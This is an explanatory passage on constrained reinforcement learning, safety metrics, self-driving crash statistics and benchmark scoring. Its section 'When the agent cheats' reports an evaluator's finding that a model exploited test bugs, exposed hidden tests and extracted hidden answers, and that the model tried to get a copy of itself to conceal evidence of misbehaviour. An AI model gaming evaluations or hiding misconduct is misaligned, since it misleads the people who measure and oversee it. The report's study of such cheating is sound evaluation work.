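where d is the cost limit. A policy whose expected cost exceeds d is ruled out, however much reward it earns. A designer can add further costs with their own limits, for example one for collisions and one for hard braking.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that safety requirements are naturally expressed as limits. They write that once a requirement is met, reducing the measured harm further generally doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. This argument is more convincing for noise than for collisions, since preventing one more collision is always worth something.

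### How the algorithm finds the weight

The most common algorithms for this problem turn the limit back into a penalty. They use a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ is a penalty weight. For any fixed λ, the policy with the highest L is the one that would be best if each step's reward were reduced by λ times its cost. The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ with an ordinary learning method, measures the cost, and then changes the weight:

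new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. The weight λ rises while harm exceeds the limit d and falls while harm is below it. It cannot fall below 0, because a negative weight would reward harm. The designer sets d, and the algorithm finds the λ that suits the environment.

### A limit of 0.05 collisions per trip

Suppose a car has two policies. The fast one gets a reward of 10 per trip and causes 0.2 collisions on average, while the slow one gets 7 and causes none. With a penalty of λ per collision, the fast policy scores 10 − 0.2λ and the slow one scores 7, so they score the same at λ = 15.

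Now suppose the limit is 0.05 collisions per trip. Driving fast every time exceeds it, with 0.2 collisions per trip, while driving slowly every time causes none but earns only 7. The best solution is to drive fast on a random quarter of the trips. That causes an average of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 collisions per trip and earns an average of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.75.

No fixed weight makes this solution the only best one. If the weight is below 15, the car should always drive fast, and if it is above 15, the car should always drive slowly. At exactly 15, both policies score 7, and so does every mixture of them, so a car trained with that weight could end up with any collision rate from 0 to 0.2.

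Ordinary reinforcement learning problems don't require such randomness, because at least one of the best policies always makes the same choice in the same situation. Limits can make randomness necessary. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages in a broad class of finite problems, an agent with K limits never needs to randomise in more than K situations. With one limit, the car might need to choose at random, but at no more than one junction.

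The update rule reaches the right mixture by switching back and forth. Take a step size of 20 and a weight of 14.5, and assume the car immediately adopts whichever policy is better:

| Round | Weight | Better policy | Collisions per trip | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 | fast | 0.2 | +3 |
| 2 | 17.5 | slow | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 16.5 | slow | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 15.5 | slow | 0 | −1 |

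The weight is then 14.5 again and the cycle repeats. Over the four rounds, the car averages 0.05 collisions and a reward of 7.75, exactly matching the best solution. But a designer who stops training and keeps only the latest policy gets either a car with four times the permitted collisions or one that is slower than it needs to be.

The tie at 15 arises because the car has only two policies to choose from. If a medium-speed policy earned 9 with 0.05 collisions, any weight between about 6.7 and 40 would select it. A designer could then find a suitable weight by hand, and the limit would mainly save the designer that search.

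### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray and colleagues, 2019) is a set of simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms. A robot moves to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. The robot is a simple point that can turn and move, a small car, or a four-legged machine called Doggo. Each step with an unsafe interaction counts as 1 toward the limit. The limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so on average the robot could be unsafe in 2.5% of its steps.

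They compared two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with versions that adjust a penalty weight by the Lagrangian method. The standard versions were trained to maximize reward alone. A fifth algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update. The table gives results relative to PPO, averaged over 18 environments with three seeds each.

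| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods kept roughly to the limit but CPO did not, contradicting an earlier result from CPO's developers. However, the Lagrangian methods achieved only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0, so an agent can satisfy a limit by achieving nothing, just as it can avoid a large penalty by standing still. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that the results don't show each algorithm's best performance.

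### Harm while the weight settles

The update rule raises the weight only after the measured harm exceeds the limit. If the car in the example starts with a weight of 0.5, it drives fast for five rounds before the weight passes 15, and each of those rounds has four times the permitted number of collisions. A larger step size shortens this phase but makes the later swings bigger.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced the swings with a method from control engineering. The ordinary weight depends on the excess harm accumulated so far. They added a term for the current excess and another for how quickly harm is changing, so the weight can rise before the agent crosses the limit. Their method gave the best results on Safety Gym at the time.

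Later papers disagree about whether the PID version stops the oscillation. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant among algorithms that learn without a model of the environment, and credits the PID version with solving the problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that both the classical and PID versions still oscillate and often break their limits. They report that their own controller reduced violations by 74% in the best case. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also reports that its method trained more stably and safely than the baselines on Safety Gym and other simulated robot tasks, with competitive rewards.

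A better controller can reduce the harm during training but can't remove it. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms of this kind have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. That is harmless in a simulator, but it rules out learning from scratch on a public road.

### Hand-set weights compared with limits

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) compares hand-set weights with limits, using a task meant to resemble the design of video-game characters. The character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping enough energy 99% of the time.

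They first tried seven values for each penalty weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, all seven values produced a character that met it, and many of these characters also performed well on the task. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of 49 combinations produced a character that met both and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

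Limits worked well one at a time. With five at once, the character met the limits but completely failed to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. When the character fell short of that rate, the algorithm also increased the weight on the ordinary reward for progress. The character then learned to meet all the limits and reach the goal.

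The comparison isn't quite even, because the characters with hand-set weights trained for 3 million steps and those with five limits trained for 10 million. A finer search might also have found good weights. But limits saved a lot of searching, since the 343 runs took more than a billion steps in total, about a hundred times as many as one run with limits.

The automatic weight can also fail. In one test, the character had to avoid ever touching the ground, which was impossible, so the weight kept growing until learning collapsed. Roy and colleagues prevented this by scaling the weights so they always add up to 1.

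A more recent comparison gives a less clear result. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) trained a network to adapt to new tasks from its recent experience, without further changes to its parameters. They then added a penalty weight that rises after an episode whose cost is above the budget and falls after one whose cost is below it. In four of five environments, the adjustable weight gave a lower average cost than fixed weights chosen on the training tasks. In the fifth, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, it gave both a higher cost and a higher return.

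### Choosing the limit

A designer who doesn't know the right penalty may not know the right limit either. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that limits can be hard to choose by intuition, and mention earlier researchers who first trained an agent without limits to see the normal range of the quantity they wanted to limit. Roy and colleagues instead limit the share of time steps in which something happens, because "in lava at most 1% of the time" is easy to understand. The designer still has to choose the number, though. They allowed 1% of time steps in lava on their small map and 0.1% on a larger one.

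The same limit can also be much harder to meet in one environment than in another. Under Safety Gym's limit of 25, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 51% of PPO's return in the environments with fewer hazards and 15% in those with more.

The two-policy car shows what a designer gives up by using a limit. Suppose the slow policy earns only 4 on a second route and everything else stays the same. The break-even weight is now 30, but the best way to meet the limit of 0.05 is still to drive fast on a quarter of the trips.

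| | Slow policy earns 7 | Slow policy earns 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.05 collisions | fast on a quarter of trips | fast on a quarter of trips |
| Fixed penalty of 20 | always slow | always fast |

The limit keeps the collision rate the same on both routes, even though driving safely loses twice as much reward on the second. If a collision is as bad as losing 20 points, the fixed penalty gives the better policy on both routes. But if a regulator allows at most 0.05 collisions per trip, only the limit gives an acceptable result on the second route without wasting reward on the first.

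A penalty is better when the designer can put a value on the harm, in money or otherwise, and a limit is better when someone has already decided how much harm is allowed. The designer can also use the weight that the algorithm finds to check the limit. A weight of 15 means that allowing 0.01 more collisions per trip would add 0.15 to the reward. If the designer thinks a collision is much worse than 15 points, the limit is too loose.

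Ray and colleagues also discuss the objection that limits only move the problem, because someone still has to define the cost and may leave out a kind of harm. They reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they can learn rewards, and they expect costs to transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. This is a good reason to record harm separately from reward, even if the designer then uses a fixed penalty.

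### Rare disasters under an average limit

A limit on expected cost restricts only the average. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that such a limit treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. A car that does 1 unit of harm on one trip in 20 and a car that does 50 units on one trip in 1,000 both average 0.05 units per trip, so the same limit permits both. Eckel and colleagues propose also measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, because they consider a long run more serious than the same number of scattered steps.

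Kwon and colleagues found that the average does not always show how often an agent exceeds its budget. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a hidden speed limit, the network with the adjustable weight had a lower average cost than a network without it, but exceeded its budget in more episodes (15.8% compared with 12.3%). On Ant, the network with the adjustable weight exceeded the budget about half as often but by about twice as much each time, so the average excess was the same. They recommend reporting both how often an agent exceeds its budget and by how much.

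A designer can limit the worst outcomes instead. One option is to limit the probability that total harm exceeds some amount. Another is to limit the average harm in the worst 1% of trips, a measure called conditional value at risk. That average is 1 for the car that does 1 unit of harm on one trip in 20. It is 5 for the car with the rare disasters, because a tenth of those worst trips cause 50 units of harm and the rest cause none. A limit of 2 would allow the first car and exclude the second.

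*Saute RL* (2022) compares such methods on Safety Gym's car task, using costs recorded during training:

| Method | Task score | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 64.07 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 83.00 |
| Limit on the worst cases | 2.72 | 1.02 | 39.00 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The PID version caused less harm on average than TRPO-Lagrangian, but its most harmful episodes were worse. Sauté, which includes the remaining harm budget in what the agent observes, almost eliminated the harm with little loss of reward. These results come from one task, and the best method was the paper's own. Limits on very rare events are also hard to apply, because the algorithm needs many trips to estimate how often those events happen.

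### Can one number express every goal?

Some researchers doubt that a designer ever needs more than a reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number. Roy and colleagues cite the 2021 paper *Reward is enough* as one source for this idea.

The car with the limit of 0.05 counts against the hypothesis only if keeping to the limit is itself part of the goal. No fixed penalty makes the quarter mixture the only best policy, but a defender of the hypothesis can answer that nobody should want that mixture for its own sake. If a collision is worse than 15 points, the car should always drive slowly, and if it is less bad than that, the car should always drive fast.

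Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, a summary of a 2021 paper, give counterexamples that don't involve limits. They consider the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current situation, the action and the next situation. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and they prove that each type includes tasks that no such reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do.

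A simpler case shows why. Suppose a robot passes through two corridors and must keep to the same side, left or right, in both. Its reward in each corridor depends only on the side it takes there. Together, the returns for left-left and right-right include each of the four possible rewards once, as do the returns for left-right and right-left. The two pairs therefore have the same total, so the two consistent policies can't both score higher than the two inconsistent ones.

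The designer can solve this by including the robot's first choice in its description of the situation, so that the reward can penalise a switch. Abel and colleagues' result is therefore mainly about what rewards can express under a particular description of the situation. They also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task in a small environment, or show that none exists. In random tests on small environments, some tasks were inexpressible in nearly every setting, so the problem isn't confined to contrived cases.

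In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues credit Abel and colleagues, Bowling and colleagues, and Skalse and Abate with identifying practical objectives that ordinary rewards can't specify. The paper compares 17 ways of stating an objective and finds none that is both the most expressive and easy to optimise. Temporal logic, for instance, can express some goals that rewards can't, but a logical statement is either true or false of a trajectory. In an environment without chance, it therefore can't rank three fixed policies as best, middle and worst, which rewards can do easily.

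Roy and colleagues argue that whether a suitable reward exists for every task matters less in practice than it seems to, because such a reward may be too complicated for a person to write down. In their experiment, a designer could state the three requirements in one sentence, but 343 attempts to express them as penalties all failed.

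## What does counting penalties show about an agent?

However a designer sets the penalties, the simplest way to find out how the trained agent behaves is to count the penalised events. LearnDataSci trained its taxi for 100,000 episodes, then compared its penalties over 100 episodes with those of a taxi that chose every action at random.

| | Random taxi | Trained taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties per episode | 920.45 | 0 |
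| Actions per trip | 2,848.14 | 12.38 |

The random taxi could take this long because the tutorial removed the 200-action limit. The "penalties" are illegal pick-ups and drop-offs. Pick-up and drop-off are two of the six actions, and a taxi choosing at random is nearly always in the wrong place for them, so about a third of its actions should be illegal. In the table, it averages 920.45 penalties in 2,848.14 actions, or 32%. It collects so many penalties per episode mainly because its episodes are so long.

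### What the count adds to the return

A taxi trip that returns −2 may have taken 14 actions, one of them illegal, or 23 actions, all of them legal. On the first trip the agent misjudges where its passenger is, and on the second it takes a bad route. Counting penalties distinguishes these faults even though the returns are equal.

The count also doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. By the formula for the return, the random taxi averages about −11,111 per trip. If the penalty for an illegal action were 50 instead of 10, the same trips would average about −47,929, but the count would still be 920.45. Counts are therefore useful for comparing agents trained under different penalties. For example, Pham and colleagues could compare how often their arm collided under penalties of 100 and 200 without adjusting for the different rewards.

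The designer decides which events to count as penalties. The taxi loses 1 point for hitting a wall, the same as for any other move, so a taxi that hit a wall 50 times on every trip could still have a penalty count of 0.

### Idleness, severity and denominators

An agent can incur no penalties while doing nothing useful, like a taxi that circles without a passenger or the simulated pedestrians that learned to stand still. A penalty count should therefore be paired with a measure of completed work, such as the number of deliveries.

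A plain count also gives every event equal weight, so a car that scrapes ten kerbs scores worse than a car that kills one person. Weighting each event by its harm would correct this, but the result would depend on the weights, as the return does. Separate counts for minor damage, injuries and deaths avoid both problems, although the most serious events are usually too rare to count reliably.

Even with one kind of event, the ranking can depend on what the count is divided by. Here are three invented cars, each with 1,000 trips:

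| | City car | Motorway car | Slow car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a trip | 2 km, 400 actions | 20 km, 1,000 actions | 4 km, 2,000 actions |
| Collisions in 1,000 trips | 10 | 40 | 16 |
| Collisions per million actions | 25 | 40 | 8 |
| Collisions per 1,000 km | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The city car has the fewest collisions per trip, the slow car the fewest per action and the motorway car the fewest per kilometre. A passenger who has to make a particular trip needs to know the number of collisions per trip on that route. Collisions per kilometre is a fair substitute if the roads are similar. Collisions per action is a poor measure of safety because an agent can lower it by adding harmless actions. If the slow car waited at the kerb for another 2,000 actions per trip, its rate per action would halve, but nobody would be safer.

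### Harm during training and harm afterwards

LearnDataSci counted 0 penalties for the taxi after training. During training, a taxi that takes a random action one time in ten will make about 0.4 illegal pick-ups or drop-offs per episode, even if it already knows the best route, or about 40,000 over 100,000 episodes.

The Safety Gym results had a similar gap. PPO-Lagrangian kept roughly to the cost limit by the end of training, but its total cost over training was a quarter of PPO's. Someone who wants to use the finished policy needs to know the final cost, while someone who wants to train a physical robot needs to know the total. If an agent goes on learning while it is in use, its users are exposed both to harm from the policy it has already learned and to harm from further training.

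### How much do 100 clean episodes prove?

If each episode has a probability p of containing a failure, and the episodes are independent, the probability of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For n = 100, p is 2.95%. So if the true failure rate were 3% or more, a run of 100 clean episodes would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. LearnDataSci's result is therefore compatible with a taxi that makes a mistake on nearly 3% of its trips. Getting the bound down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean episodes. With a single failure among them, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

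Running this taxi once from every possible start is a better test than running random episodes. It can start on any of 25 squares, with the passenger at any of four stops and the destination at one of the other three, which makes 300 starts. If the policy failed from nine of them, 100 random episodes would miss all nine about 5% of the time. Running all 300 would find every failure, because the trained taxi always makes the same choice in the same situation and, without the rain setting, its moves have no element of chance. For the same reason, 100 runs from a single start would count as only one trial. Driving on a road needs the statistics because no one can list every situation a car might meet.

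In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. They used 2013 accident rates per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States and a 95% confidence level.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
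| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the 3/n bound again, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The second row is much larger because a precise estimate requires many deaths. The margin of error, as a share of the rate, is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. Measuring the death rate of safer cars this precisely would take even more driving, because they have fewer deaths per mile.

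### What driverless fleets have shown so far

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Its successor, Waymo, now runs driverless taxis and had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in the table's first cell, but it would be enough only if there had been no deaths over those miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

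The evidence is much stronger for less extreme harm. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The 95% upper bound for a count of three is about 7.8, so chance alone could hardly explain the difference. Even at that bound, the reduction would be about 87%. Most of the uncertainty is in the 58 expected crashes, which Waymo has to estimate.

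Waymo bases the estimate on police records from the areas where its cars drive. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison leaves out motorways, that the cities have practically no snow, and that Waymo can't adjust for some factors, such as the time of day. The cars also often drive empty between trips, according to Clubic, which adds to the denominator.

For injury crashes, Waymo also applies a 32% correction to the human rate because people don't report every minor crash to the police. Auto.cz gives the resulting rates as 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers. Without the correction, the human rate would be between 1.6 and 1.8, and Waymo's would still be about three-quarters lower.

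An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The difference varied widely between cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

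IIHS also had to decide which events to count. Companies must report incidents that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, and the researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles were comparable to crashes by human drivers. Counting every report would have made the vehicles look more than four times as dangerous. The researchers could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily publishes the mileage needed to turn crash counts into rates.

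The human benchmark can mislead too. Kalra and Paddock's national figure is 1.9 crashes per million miles, less than half the 4.06 in the IIHS study. One likely reason is that IIHS counted every vehicle involved in a crash, so a collision between two cars counted twice. City driving probably explains some of the remaining difference. Someone who compared Waymo's 1.28 with the national figure would conclude that its cars crash a third less often than human drivers, rather than two-thirds less often.

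All these counts include crashes that other drivers caused. This is fair in a comparison with humans, whose crashes also count regardless of fault, but it makes the counts a poor measure of errors in the software. When Waymo's fleet had driven 96 million miles, the newsletter Understanding AI looked at 45 of the fleet's most serious crashes. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably one in which a wheel came off.

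### Miles per disengagement

Companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver can count disengagements, which are much more common than crashes. A disengagement happens when the safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. California has required companies to report disengagements, and people often compare companies by miles per disengagement.

The number of miles per disengagement depends on the safety driver as well as the car. Suppose two cars each drive 100,000 miles. The first has a nervous safety driver who takes over 100 times, once when the car would have crashed. The second has a relaxed one who takes over ten times, five of them when the car would have crashed. The second car has 10,000 miles per disengagement and the first only 1,000, although the first would have crashed a fifth as often. A company could also improve its figure by choosing easy roads, or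 by telling its drivers to wait longer before they take over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

Kalra and Paddock mention that developers can analyse a takeover afterwards to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. Counting only the takeovers judged to have prevented a crash would be more informative, but this relies on predicting what the car and everyone around it would have done. Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody is left to take over, so the measure can't be compared with the record of a driverless service.

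### The CARLA driving score

A benchmark can combine penalty counts with progress in one score. The public leaderboard for the CARLA simulator multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factors by severity, from 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian to 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes its route but hits two vehicles, at 0.60 each, scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 36.

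This deals with two faults of a plain count, because a parked car scores 0 and hitting a pedestrian is penalised more than running a stop sign. But it can also lower a car's expected score for driving further. Suppose a car on a 10 km route hits other vehicles at random, on average once every 2 km. Each kilometre adds a tenth of the route, while each collision removes 40% of the car's score so far. At half a collision per kilometre, the expected loss is 20% of the score per kilometre. After 5 km, that loss equals the gain from driving another kilometre, and from then on the expected score falls.

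If collisions happen at random, the average factor is e^(−0.4m), where m is the expected number of collisions. Stopping at 5 km gives an average score of 0.5 × e^(−1), or about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with e^(−2), or about 0.14, for finishing. The best place to stop would still be 5 km if the route were 100 km long. Stopping is easy because the leaderboard ends the route when a car has been blocked for 180 seconds and keeps the score up to that point.

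Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed how much a real entry could gain. They estimated that their model's infractions multiplied its score by 0.43 per kilometre, so that it should stop after about 1.2 km. In practice they made it stop after 1.5 km. These are the results for the same model on routes that average 12 km:

| | Drives on | Stops early |
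|---|---|---|
| Route completed | 68.5% | 11.5% |
| Infraction factor | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Driving score | 0.96 | 5.10 |

The score rose fivefold although the car drove no better and covered a sixth of the distance. On short routes of about 150 metres, each with one difficult situation, the model scored 84. Long routes have around 100 such situations, and most of the gap between 84 and the long-route score of 0.96 comes from multiplying together the penalties for every infraction on a route.

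The best score on Leaderboard 2.0 was 6.8 out of 100, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). Zimmerlin and colleagues note that no good entry completed more than about 18% of its routes, and infer that all of them stopped early, deliberately or not. CARLA says participants had worked out that stopping early raised their scores, and it changed the scoring formula in March 2025 for that reason. Low completion alone would be weak evidence of a strategy, because cars also get stuck.

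The new infraction factor, set out in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, is

1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for its severity. The first infraction lowers the score about as much as before, but later ones lower it less.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Factor for one infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
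| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Five collisions with vehicles now give a factor of 0.22 instead of 0.08. The car in the example scores about 0.26 on average if it finishes the 10 km route and about 0.22 if it stops at 5 km, so stopping early at a fixed point no longer raises its score.

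A car that keeps track of its own collisions could still gain by stopping. If the same car reaches 9 km without a collision, it scores 90 out of 100 by stopping there. If it drives on, it may score 100, but the risk of a collision in the last kilometre lowers its average score to about 82. Only about one run in 90 would get that far without a collision, so the incentive to stop is much weaker than it was.

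Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, basing the factor on infractions per kilometre. The score then rises in proportion to the distance completed. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this version for long routes and the official score for shorter ones. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, and the CARLA team warns against comparing Leaderboard 2.0 scores with 2.1 scores.

### When the agent cheats

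With language-model agents, it can be unclear whether an episode was a success or a failure. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

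METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
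|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the cheating attempts are discarded and 80% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure and within it under the other two rules.

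Counting cheating as failure is right if the question is whether the model does the work as instructed. It may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding attempts with cheating can overstate it if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the scorer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmarks to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

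All three figures also depend on METR noticing the cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misconduct was so easy to see, because this suggests that testers would notice worse behaviour too. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model METR tested tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks that ruling out such concealment would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

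## What does the average reward per action measure?

Besides counting penalties, LearnDataSci compared its two taxis by average reward per move. The random taxi scored −3.90 and the trained one 0.70. The tutorial treats a higher average as a sign that the taxi reaches its destination as fast as possible with the fewest penalties, which is true for these two taxis but not for some others.

### From the return to the reward per action

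A completed trip with T actions, P of them illegal, has a return of 21 − 9P − T. Dividing by T gives

reward per action = (21 − 9P)/T − 1

The random taxi averaged 920.45 illegal actions and 2,848.14 actions per trip, so the formula gives (21 − 8,284.05)/2,848.14 − 1 = −3.90. The trained taxi took no illegal actions and averaged 12.38 actions per trip, so the formula gives 21/12.38 − 1 = 0.70. Both results match the published figures to six decimal places.

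Deliveries barely affect the random taxi's score. Its trips are so long that 21/T is only 0.007, and the rest of the score is −1 minus nine times the share of illegal actions. With the same number of actions and penalties but no delivery, it would have scored −3.91. The trained taxi's score depends only on the length of its trips. Anyone who already knows the penalties and actions per completed trip learns nothing from the reward per action.

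### The circling taxi

Suppose taxi A delivers its passenger after three illegal attempts, while taxi B circles until the time limit and delivers nobody.

| | Taxi A | Taxi B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 13 | 200 |
| Illegal actions | 3 | 0 |
| Passengers delivered | 1 | 0 |
| Return | −19 | −200 |
| Reward per action | −1.46 | −1 |

Taxi A has the higher return, and the passenger would surely prefer it. Taxi B has the higher reward per action and fewer penalties. LearnDataSci suggests choosing the learning rate and other settings by the ratio of reward to time steps, and perhaps tracking penalties as well. Here, tracking penalties would make B, the wrong choice, look safer.

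A taxi that circles legally averages −1 per action however long it continues. A delivery averages more than that only if 21 − 9P is positive, which allows at most two illegal actions. An extra action raises the average whenever its own reward is higher than the average so far, so a taxi with three or more illegal actions can raise its average by wasting time. If A made 13 pointless moves before its delivery, its average reward per action would rise from −1.46 to −1.23, while its return would fall from −19 to −32.

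The two measures can also disagree about good trips. Suppose a trip takes at least seven actions. One taxi makes an illegal attempt and needs eight, while another makes no illegal attempts but takes a detour and needs 15. The second taxi does better, with a return of 6 against the first taxi's 4, but the first looks better by reward per action, with 0.5 against 0.4.

Dividing by the number of actions changes the penalty for taking longer. A trip's reward per action exceeds some level ρ exactly when its return is still above 0 after subtracting ρ for each of its T actions. At ρ = 0.5, the eight wasted moves lose 12 points instead of 8, while the illegal attempt loses 10.5 instead of 10. If ρ is negative, the subtraction becomes a bonus. At ρ = −1, the bonus cancels the step penalty completely, so circling loses no points.

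### Two ways to average

Even for trips without mistakes, the average reward per action depends on how the evaluator calculates it. A trip of seven actions returns 14, or 2 per action, and a trip of 21 actions returns 0, or 0 per action. Averaging the two per-action rewards gives 1.0, but dividing the total reward by the total number of actions gives 14/28 = 0.5.

The choice of method can reverse a comparison. If another taxi takes 13 actions for each of the same two passengers, it scores 0.62 by either method. Averaging the ratios ranks it below the first taxi, while dividing the totals ranks it above. The second taxi also has the higher total return, 16 against 14. When every trip ends in a delivery without illegal actions, dividing the totals always ranks taxis by their return, because both the score and the return depend only on the total number of actions.

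Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, give a familiar example of the problem. A car that travels equal distances at 20 km/h and 40 km/h averages about 27 km/h, not 30, because it spends twice as long at the lower speed.

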